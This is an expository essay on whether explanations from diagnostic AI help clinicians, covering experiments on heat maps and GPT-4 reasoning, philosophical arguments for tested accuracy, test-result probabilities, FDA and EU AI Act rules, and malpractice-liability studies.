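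The two results may not conflict, because chance could account for the difference between them. The 95% ranges, estimated from the reported significance tests, are about −1 to 3 points for the first study and 0.6 to 5 points for the second. Each dermatologist in the second study diagnosed 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an image.

A more serious problem is that the explanations always came second. Dermatologists may do better the second time they see a mole because of the extra look or the practice. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors don't remember medical images well, but practice could help even those who have forgotten the image. The researchers could have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations by giving half the participants the explanations first.

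The 2025 study also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. Without explanations, they fixed their gaze on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed with the classifier and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. When the classifier was wrong, however, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

It is also unclear who benefits most from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians with the most experience of examining moles under magnification gained the most, while those who rarely did so were less accurate with explanations than with the prediction alone. In the 2025 study, there was no link between benefit and years of experience. In the insulin study, the junior doctors benefited.

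In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, separate groups of radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, which avoids the problem of a second look. Those who had an AI without explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, and those who also had explanations reached 83.8%, a difference of 4.7 points (margin of error 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%, so the gain probably came from fewer false alarms. This is stronger evidence than either melanoma study that adding an explanation to a prediction can improve diagnosis.

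### GPT-4's written explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work without AI and the rest to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with its mistakes left in.

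| | One diagnosis, little or no explanation | Five ranked diagnoses | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges for following GPT-4 reflect whether its explanation was correct. For the list of five diagnoses, the figures refer to the first one.

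Radiologists who saw a chain of thought were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 14.2 points. Some of this difference may come from the diagnoses themselves, because GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote a chain of thought and 15 when it didn't. The extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points if every radiologist who saw it got the case right and would otherwise have got it wrong. Its actual contribution is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have solved the case without help.

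Spitzer and colleagues tried to allow for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the chain of thought still did better. But they found no significant effect when they compared the groups only on cases where GPT-4 was right for every group or wrong for every group. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases in which AI made the most difference, and with fewer cases a real effect is harder to detect. However, it tests the explanation more directly, because it doesn't rely on a statistical model to correct for the extra correct diagnosis.

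The researchers think the chain of thought helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. It did seem to help compared with the ranked list, but radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who had little or no explanation (25–31%). If the chain of thought had any effect beyond the extra correct diagnosis, it may have been to make radiologists more willing to accept GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right. These percentages come from only four wrong diagnoses with a chain of thought and five without, and the cases weren't all the same.

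The high figures for the list are a reason for caution about this format, even though it resembles good medical practice. Doctors write down several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ready-made list of five may make it seem that no other diagnosis is possible.

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 general practitioners explanations for lung diagnoses as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, took longest with flowcharts and found decision trees least tiring, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The doctors chose from three answers and were right 95.5% of the time with an AI that made more mistakes and 97.5% with a more reliable one. The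 study also had no group without explanations.

### Similar cases, opposing arguments and altered images

Ud Din and colleagues found more promising results for explanations that require clinicians to make a comparison. The two positive safety results in their review come from such experiments, both led by Federico Cabitza. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar earlier cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. They made more accurate diagnoses than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability.

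A plausible reason for these results is that a heat map usually supports the diagnosis the AI has already given, so a doctor can glance at it and agree. If she sees an argument on each side, she has to decide which is stronger. In a separate experiment, several of the same researchers found that coloured heat maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists who already had the AI's predictions.

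But two experiments led by the same researcher, with 26 clinicians in total, are weak evidence. The gain from similar cases was only 2.1 points. The opposing arguments might also have worked by making clinicians slow down, regardless of what the arguments contained. To test this, researchers would need a group that had to pause and reconsider without seeing any explanation.

Showing clinicians similar cases doesn't always protect against errors. When Gallée and colleagues (2024) showed six clinicians prototypes and scores for named attributes, the clinicians became more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

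The largest study in the review supports counterfactual images, but its participants were not medical experts. Mertes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images, LIME explanations or heat maps from a third method. Those who saw counterfactual images reported more trust and satisfaction and understood the AI better. Ud Din and colleagues consider it the most rigorous study in their review but acknowledge that the results may not apply to clinicians. A radiologist may notice that the change in an altered X-ray doesn't look like disease, even if a layperson finds the image clear and convincing. Every participant also saw an explanation, so the study didn't measure what counterfactual images add to a prediction alone.

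The most direct comparison between heat maps and explanations based on named findings comes from prostate MRI. Gulum and colleagues found in one study that heat maps and similar methods did not help ten radiologists detect tumours. In another, ten radiologists rated such methods poorly, mainly because the methods marked the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues (2023) gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on clinical concepts and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scoring. The studies used different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the difference. In a larger study by Bashir and colleagues (2025), 46 clinicians at six hospitals tested concept-based explanations of fetal ultrasound scans and judged them useful in about three-quarters of cases, but these ratings do not show whether the explanations changed the clinicians'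 decisions.

The errors clinicians can catch also depend on which part of the AI's reasoning an explanation covers. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used an AI that assessed how far a cancer had spread. Explanations that let them check individual lesions helped them find local errors, but did little to help them judge how the AI had got from the lesions to the stage.

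None of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians over time. A doctor who sees hundreds of explanations might learn which ones accompany mistakes, or might stop reading them. The reviewers also found no studies that measured what happened to patients.

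## Whether tested accuracy can replace an explanation

The experiments give little reason to expect that explanations will reliably help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Some philosophers and doctors argue that clinicians can do without explanations if researchers have tested the model's accuracy well enough.

### The case for putting accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. London argues that a theory of why a treatment should work is often less reliable than a test of whether it does. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of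 clinical trials showed that this theory was false.

London argues that doctors' own judgement is also opaque, because they combine many clues in ways they can't fully describe. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at such tasks and undervalue statistical methods.

If a black box detects 95 of 100 cancers and a readable model detects 90, a hospital that chooses the readable one misses five more cancers. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's view that preferring simpler models across the board, without assurance of some offsetting benefit, is "simply a lethal prejudice". Rudin claims that readable models are often just as accurate, and where this is true, hospitals don't have to choose between accuracy and readability.

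London would limit even an accurate model to the specific tasks on which researchers have validated it with data from varied settings. He also wants trials that compare the model with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

He considers the pneumonia model correct in predicting a low risk of death for patients with asthma who get the usual care, and fears that readable models make people more likely to mistake such an association for a cause. But Caruana and colleagues found the asthma term by reading their model. The association would have improved the model's score in a test on the same hospital records. A trial of sending low-risk patients home might have exposed the problem, but only by endangering people with asthma.

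Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with a different argument. They argued that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient, because an explanation that approximates the model may be wrong for that patient. They would rely instead on thorough validation, including external validation. Oakden-Rayner's study of chest drains showed that this validation has to include the relevant subgroups.

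In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor may believe an unexplained result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for this reliability: comparison with known answers, checks that results are not an artefact of the model's design, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that a separate explanation program can justify the same trust, because that program is opaque too and would itself need explaining.

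That objection is weaker than it seems, because if a good record can justify trust in an opaque classifier, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method that researchers have tested. The objection also doesn't apply to a short points score, which needs no separate explanation method. Durán and Jongsma present their approach as not requiring transparency, but they later describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that commentators questioned the merits of their approach as an alternative to transparency.

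They also accept that a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, for safety, while another waits for the first symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. Both can believe the prediction. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between believing a result and being justified in acting on it, and still see reasons to fear black-box algorithms. In a 2025 review of the wider debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

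### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A classifier may have the same weights in every hospital, just as aspirin contains the same compound, but its output depends on images that vary with the scanner, the staff and the patients. In the pneumonia experiments by Zech and colleagues, the network that did best on new patients from its training hospitals did worst in Indiana. Durán and Jongsma cite Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and whose reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. If a supplier retrains its software, the weights change too, so the new version is more like a new drug than a new batch of the old one.

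Drugs also affect people differently, and London points out that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials. But doctors usually have some idea of which differences matter, such as kidney function or other medicines. With an end-to-end classifier, perhaps nobody knows whether the patient's age or the make of the scanner matters.

Another difference is that a drug trial compares what happens to patients who do and don't receive the drug, whereas an accuracy study compares a model's outputs with labels. The model can help patients only if someone responds to its output in a way that benefits them.

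*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a model that researchers in Copenhagen trained to recognise cardiac arrest from emergency calls. On recorded calls, it detected more cases than the dispatchers had, and detected them faster, although a smaller share of its alerts were correct. In a randomised trial, the model then analysed live calls and alerted dispatchers without giving reasons. It again missed fewer cases than the dispatchers did, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked without them.

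Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have made dispatchers reluctant to rely on the alerts. She also mentions poor communication and training and the number of false alarms, but notes that no study has investigated the reasons. The trial shows that superior accuracy may not improve decisions, but it doesn't show that an explanation would have helped.

Hatherley and colleagues argue in a 2023 paper that a less accurate but readable model could sometimes do more good, because experts are more likely to reject advice from a system they find opaque. If doctors acted on 70% of the cancers that the black box detects and 80% of those that the readable model detects, the black box would lead to treatment for about 67 of the 100 patients and the readable model for 72. This would be true even if the doctors had no good reason for their preference. But doctors might also accept more of the readable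 model's false alarms, as explanations may have led people to do in some experiments. Only a comparison of the two models in use could show which is better for patients.

The analogy with drugs therefore supports a stricter standard than accuracy on a test set. The trials London asks for would meet that standard, but Ud Din and colleagues found none among their imaging studies.

### What a positive result means for one patient

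Even if a model is perfectly stable, its results can mean different things in different clinics. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so 90 of every 100 patients with a disease get a positive result. Its specificity is also 90%, so 90 of every 100 patients without the disease get a negative result. The table shows the results when two clinics each test 1,000 patients.

| | Clinic where 10% have the disease | Clinic where 1% have it |
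|---|---|---|
| Correct positive results | 90 | 9 |
| False positive results | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 50% | 8% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 1.2% | 0.1% |

In symbols, if *p* is the share of patients with the disease,

chance that a positive result is right = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

A supplier could truthfully advertise the model as 90% accurate in both clinics, even though about eleven of every twelve positive results in the second would be wrong. If a different scanner lowered the specificity to 80%, a positive result would be right only 33% of the time in the first clinic and 4% in the second.

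A doctor who relies on accuracy therefore has to estimate how likely the disease was before the test. A positive result from this classifier has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%), which would raise the feverish woman's chance of pneumonia from 25–42% to 75–87%. The practitioners in the survey overestimated her starting chance at 80%, and an accurate classifier wouldn't correct that mistake, because a positive result would raise their estimate to 97%.

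She also needs the model's sensitivity and specificity, measured in patients like this one, at a similar stage of disease, with similar equipment and the same software version. And she needs to know whether the model has already used some of the evidence behind her own estimate, such as the patient's age. Most doctors can't find this out alone, so hospitals and suppliers would have to establish it and report it with the model's result.

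### When the model and the clinical findings disagree

A doctor deciding whether to defer to a more accurate model needs to know how often it is right when they disagree. Its overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because it also includes all the easy cases on which they agree. Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, they each answer yes or no, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the model is right in 18 of those, or 69%. If the patient belongs to a group in which the model is right in only 70% of cases and the doctor is still right in 80%, the model is right in only 37% of their disagreements.

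If the doctor has reliable accuracy figures for the classifier, she can combine its result with her own estimate instead of choosing between them. A negative result from the classifier in the table has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, and would lower the feverish woman's chance of pneumonia to about 4–7%. That is below the 10% threshold mentioned earlier, under which a doctor need not test further. The calculation assumes that the figures apply to this patient and that the starting estimate didn't already take the X-ray into account.

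When those assumptions are doubtful, the doctor should first check that the image belongs to the right patient, is of good quality and is of a kind the model was tested on. She can then re-examine the patient, ask a colleague to read the image without seeing the output, or order a test that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. How long she can wait depends on the harm that delay or unnecessary treatment could do. If a patient has sudden chest pain and no breath sounds on one side, a negative result from a pneumothorax classifier that performs poorly on images without a chest drain is no reason to stop looking for a collapsed lung.

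A clinician who disagrees with a human colleague can ask what he saw. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes what Maya Krishnan calls the reconciliation problem, in which a clinician who can't understand a model's reasoning can't rationally resolve a disagreement with it. This seems too strong, because she can weigh the model's result by its reliability. However, she can't tell whether the model has detected something she missed or has responded to a marker at the edge of the image.

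### Whether an approximate explanation is good enough

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring argue that an explanation can help with such decisions without reproducing the model's computation. People rely on human experts whose accounts of their own reasoning are also inaccurate, and scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. As evidence that explanations help, Hatherley and colleagues cite the chest X-ray experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They also cite research in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

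The radiology result shows that a heat map can be useful, but not that it was useful as an explanation. A map from a separate network trained to locate lesions might have helped just as much. The comparison with simplified scientific models is also weak, because a physicist who ignores friction knows what she has left out and roughly when it matters, while a doctor usually doesn't know where a heat map misrepresents the classifier. Human explanations are a better comparison, but they include claims about the patient that a colleague can check, and a heat map doesn't.

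Hatherley and colleagues concede that an explanation may not justify a model's output. They suggest combining the explanation with what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which cover how the developers designed the system, tried to avoid bias and worked with its users. Information about the model's reliability, training data and known weak points would add support. But much of that information could justify relying on the model without an explanation of the individual result.

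Researchers could measure what the explanation adds by testing it like a clinical sign. Suppose that, in the clinic where a positive result is right 50% of the time, heat maps fall on the diseased-looking area in 90% of correct positive results and 60% of false ones. A map on that area then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the chance that the result is right to 60%. A map elsewhere has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers the chance to 20%. If maps fell on that area equally often in correct and false results, they would not help the doctor decide whether to accept the result. Researchers would have to test the accuracy of any explanation used this way, and repeat the test wherever the scanner or the patients changed.

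Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can increase over-reliance. To limit this, they recommend measures such as making clinicians record their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before seeing the AI's advice. They present post hoc explanations as one useful tool among several. This is a more modest claim than the one Hatherley and his 2023 co-authors rejected, that such methods could resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability.

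### Reasons owed to patients

Apart from whether explanations lead to better decisions, philosophers including Bjerring and Busch (2021) have raised a concern about the patient's part in those decisions. Hildt states the argument in general terms, saying that people need adequate knowledge of their options to choose autonomously, and that with a black box they can decide only whether to rely on it.

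Durán and Jongsma reply that opacity isn't the main threat. Suppose a system ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive, but a patient cares more about avoiding suffering. She loses her choice if the system offers only the top treatment, even if it explains the ranking perfectly. If her doctor describes several treatments, with their risks and side effects, she can choose according to her own values without knowing how the system works.

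This reply works well for choosing between treatments, if someone has measured the risks in similar patients. It is less convincing when the patient doubts the diagnosis. If the model relied on someone else's smoking history, she could correct the mistake only if she knew that smoking had affected the diagnosis. Knowing the model's average accuracy would not help her find that error.

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *“Just” accuracy?* that reasons matter most when patients compete for something scarce. Many countries give donated livers to the patients at greatest risk of dying while they wait, using a score based on three blood measurements. A newer British system uses 28 facts about donor and recipient to predict who would benefit most. Neural networks may predict transplant outcomes even more accurately, but nobody can say how much each fact contributed to the prediction.

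Such a network could favour patients by ethnicity or place of residence even if its developers removed both from the data, because other measurements can stand in for them. Rueda and colleagues distinguish fair outcomes, which greater accuracy may improve, from fair procedures, which require reasons that people can examine and challenge. They think a patient who drops down the list, and may die as a result, is entitled to ask why.

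Comparing the network's decisions across groups would test for the bias more directly than an importance score for each measurement, which might not reveal it. But this audit would only partly answer the patient's complaint. She could still object that nobody can state the rule that put her behind someone else or say whether it was applied correctly to her.

Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy may matter more than explanation when three livers are available for three suitable patients, because every patient gets one. Most diagnoses don't deprive another patient of anything, so the fairness argument applies less directly to them. It applies directly when a hospital uses a diagnostic score to decide who gets the last intensive care bed.

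### What two citizens' juries chose

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked two juries of 18 members of the public to make this choice in February 2019. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, were selected to resemble the population of England. Each spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants and deciding how to deal with offenders.

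For each use, the jurors chose between three systems. The most accurate gave no explanation, and the least accurate explained its decisions fully.

| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

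In the medical cases, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the most accurate system. They said it would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. In the other two cases, more of them wanted people to be able to learn from a decision or challenge it. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. The comparison fits the patient who receives the kidney better than the one who doesn't. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors still considered an explanation at least fairly important. Some jurors worried that the data would favour people who were already healthier.

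The votes don't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. The organisers set the accuracy of the three systems to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. The witnesses for the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those for the other cases were mainly people who would use the systems, and this may have influenced the jurors. The jurors were also told how accurate each system was, whereas a patient may not know whether the advertised figure holds at her hospital.

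Doctors may choose differently. In a survey of 170 physicians cited by Van der Veer and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey didn't ask how much accuracy they would give up for it. Doctors may want reasons partly because they have to answer for their decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider separate rules for different uses of AI instead of a universal right to an explanation. Their findings informed guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator.

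## What the law asks of diagnostic software and its users

The jurors in Manchester and Coventry chose between a full explanation and none, but lawmakers have mostly asked for documentation. A supplier can document how it trained a classifier, which patients' data it used, and how often the classifier is right, without being able to explain why one woman's X-ray scored 0.87. Documentation is also enough to meet most of the duties in American and European law that seem to require explanations of individual results, and the rest seldom cover an ordinary image classifier.

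### The American exemption

In the United States, software that diagnoses disease is normally a medical device, and its maker usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The conditions are in *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j* of the U.S. Code. The FDA divides them into four criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. Software is exempt only if it meets all four:

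1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

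The first two criteria depend on the kind of data the software takes in. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern. A radiologist's written report is medical information, but the X-ray it describes is not. A program that takes "right lower lobe consolidation" from the report and looks up the recommended treatments may therefore be exempt, while a program that finds the consolidation on the X-ray is a device.

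An end-to-end image classifier fails the first criterion, so it is not exempt even if someone can review the basis for its output. The FDA's examples of devices include software that highlights abnormalities on an image and assesses their severity. Neither adding a heat map nor switching to a model simple enough to read would exempt the software.

The classifier's maker must then show that it is safe and effective. *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360c* of the U.S. Code requires this to be judged for the people and conditions the device is meant for, by weighing its probable benefit against its probable risk. Evidence of effectiveness must normally come from well-controlled investigations. Many makers of image software instead show that their product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Either way, a maker can get an opaque classifier authorised on evidence of its performance.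 This resembles London's position, although the evidence may fall well short of the trials he wants.

### What a professional should be able to review

The fourth criterion matters most for software that works from patient records. The statute doesn't define the "basis" of a recommendation, so the FDA recommends what developers should show. Its guidance isn't binding, and developers may use another approach that lets a professional review the basis.

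| What the FDA recommends showing | What it describes |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | The system |
| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good they must be | The system |
| A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, including patient groups in which performance is untested or varies widely | The system |
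| Relevant facts about this patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | The patient |

The FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. For example, a program that recommends treatments for kidney failure can show which criteria in the guidelines the patient meets. Software that follows written rules can do this easily, but it is much harder for a network that combines thousands of weak associations.

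The FDA gives an example of software that falls short. It reads a patient's record and the written report of her latest mammogram, then lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling explains its purpose and summarises its performance. But the labelling doesn't adequately disclose which inputs the software considers, or give enough detail about the development and validation data for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The software also doesn't identify the key variables behind a recommendation. The first two faults are gaps in the documentation, while the third concerns the individual patient.

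Such software counts as a device, but its developer can still seek authorisation with evidence of performance. The developer could also try to meet the fourth criterion by correcting the documentation and adding a list of key variables, perhaps from SHAP. The FDA suggests that developers may need to test whether professionals can use such information, but it sets no test of whether a list is faithful to the model. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

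Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it uses only the patient's record. The FDA moved this restriction from the third criterion to the fourth in the 6 January 2026 version of its guidance. It justifies the restriction on the grounds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. But the experiments described earlier suggest that clinicians may rely too much on software even when they have an explanation and time to read it.

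### Information and oversight in the European Union

The European Union regulates diagnostic software through its medical device laws, and the AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI medical devices need such an assessment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives an unofficial consolidated text of the Act.

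Article 13 of the Act requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer (the Act's term for the user, usually a hospital) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also cover performance in particular groups and the data used for training and testing. A supplier that knew its pneumothorax classifier did worse on patients without chest drains would have good reason to include that in the instructions.

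The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". This wording seems to require a supplier to describe any explanation feature the system has, not to build one. The general duty to make outputs interpretable could require more. A doctor interprets a score of 0.87 correctly in one sense if she knows how often patients with that score have pneumonia, even if she doesn't know what in the X-ray produced it. Article 13 doesn't clearly require the supplier to give her both kinds of information.

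Article 14 concerns human oversight. Suppliers must design and provide a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available;
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to assign human oversight of diagnostic software to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A radiologist in this role must therefore be free to reject a classifier's output, but Article 14 doesn't expressly entitle her to know the reasons for that output. Warning her about automation bias may also do little good if she can't tell which outputs are wrong.

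These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance. The Commission can also limit particular duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, and must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission proposed another change in December 2025. It would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The duties that take effect in 2028 may therefore differ from those in the current text.

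### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. If a decision based on a system's output significantly affects someone, and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

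But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Most diagnostic devices are high-risk because they fall under the device laws listed in Annex I. Annex III doesn't list ordinary diagnosis, so the feverish woman couldn't use Article 86 to ask why the classifier gave her X-ray a score of 0.87. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them also covers only Annex III systems.

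Annex III lists systems for sorting patients in emergency care. If a hospital used such software to decide who saw a doctor first, a patient who waited too long could have a right to an explanation. The list also includes software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential services, including healthcare. These decisions can put one person behind another or deny her a service, and Rueda and colleagues thought reasons mattered most in such cases.

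Even then, the hospital would not necessarily have to explain the network's computation. It might tell the patient that software ranked her as low priority based on her breathing rate and blood pressure, and that a nurse confirmed the ranking. That describes the software's role and some elements of the decision, but it is less clear whether it would be enough if nobody knew how the software had weighed those measurements.

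Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, and it is doubtful that a patient could rely on Article 86 before then.

Data-protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force, may offer another route to an explanation. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These are the decisions described in Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor examines the patient, considers the score and chooses the treatment herself, the decision isn't solely automated, so the patient probably can't use this right to demand the reasons for the score.

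Having a doctor sign off on a diagnosis may not always free a hospital from the duty to explain it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors approved every output without looking at the images. Where the right to an explanation applies, the court held in 2025 that the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how, and that a complex formula is not enough.

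A patient can ask for a copy of her personal data and have mistakes corrected, such as another person's smoking history entered in her record. She does not need to know whether the mistakes affected her diagnosis.

### When a clinician overrules the software

Neither the FDA's criteria nor the AI Act determines who is to blame when a diagnosis is wrong. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused harm. A clinician can defend herself without explaining how a classifier works, but she has to answer evidence that her decision was unreasonable, and a correct AI result that she rejected can look like such evidence.

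Researchers have tested this with members of the public acting as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants and two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read a version without AI or one of four versions that gave different information about the AI.

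AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that study participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. Telling participants the AI's error rates reduced this effect. According to the podcast Code & Cure, radiologists gained little protection when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

The error rates matter because a juror who knows only that the AI was right this time may assume it is usually right. Where a disease is rare, as in the second of the two clinics compared earlier, most positive results can be false. A radiologist who rejects a positive result is then usually correct, even if she is wrong about the patient who later sues. Records of the system's performance may therefore help her more in court than an explanation of the individual result. A heat map could even hurt her defence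 if it had highlighted the bleed she missed.

The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Doctors gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible harm (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, although the mistake and the harm were the same.

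These experiments measure how laypeople react to short descriptions. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and follow a judge's instructions, so the results don't show how a court would rule. But they suggest that a clinician who rejects an AI result should be able to show that she looked at the image herself, looked again when the AI result differed from hers, and had a medical reason for her conclusion. She can record that reason without knowing how the software reached its result. For instance, she might note that the flagged area was an artefact caused by the patient moving.

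A clinician who follows a wrong result would need to show much the same thing. She could point to evidence that the software was suitable for this kind of patient and image, and to her own findings that supported its diagnosis. In both lawsuits in the larger experiment, the radiologist had missed something, so the results provide little evidence about lawsuits against a doctor who treats a healthy patient because of a false alarm.

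Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors in the team's earlier work were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. Radiologists who fear being blamed for overruling AI may therefore start to follow up every alarm. One of the researchers warns that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra scans and tests, and that everyone shares the cost.
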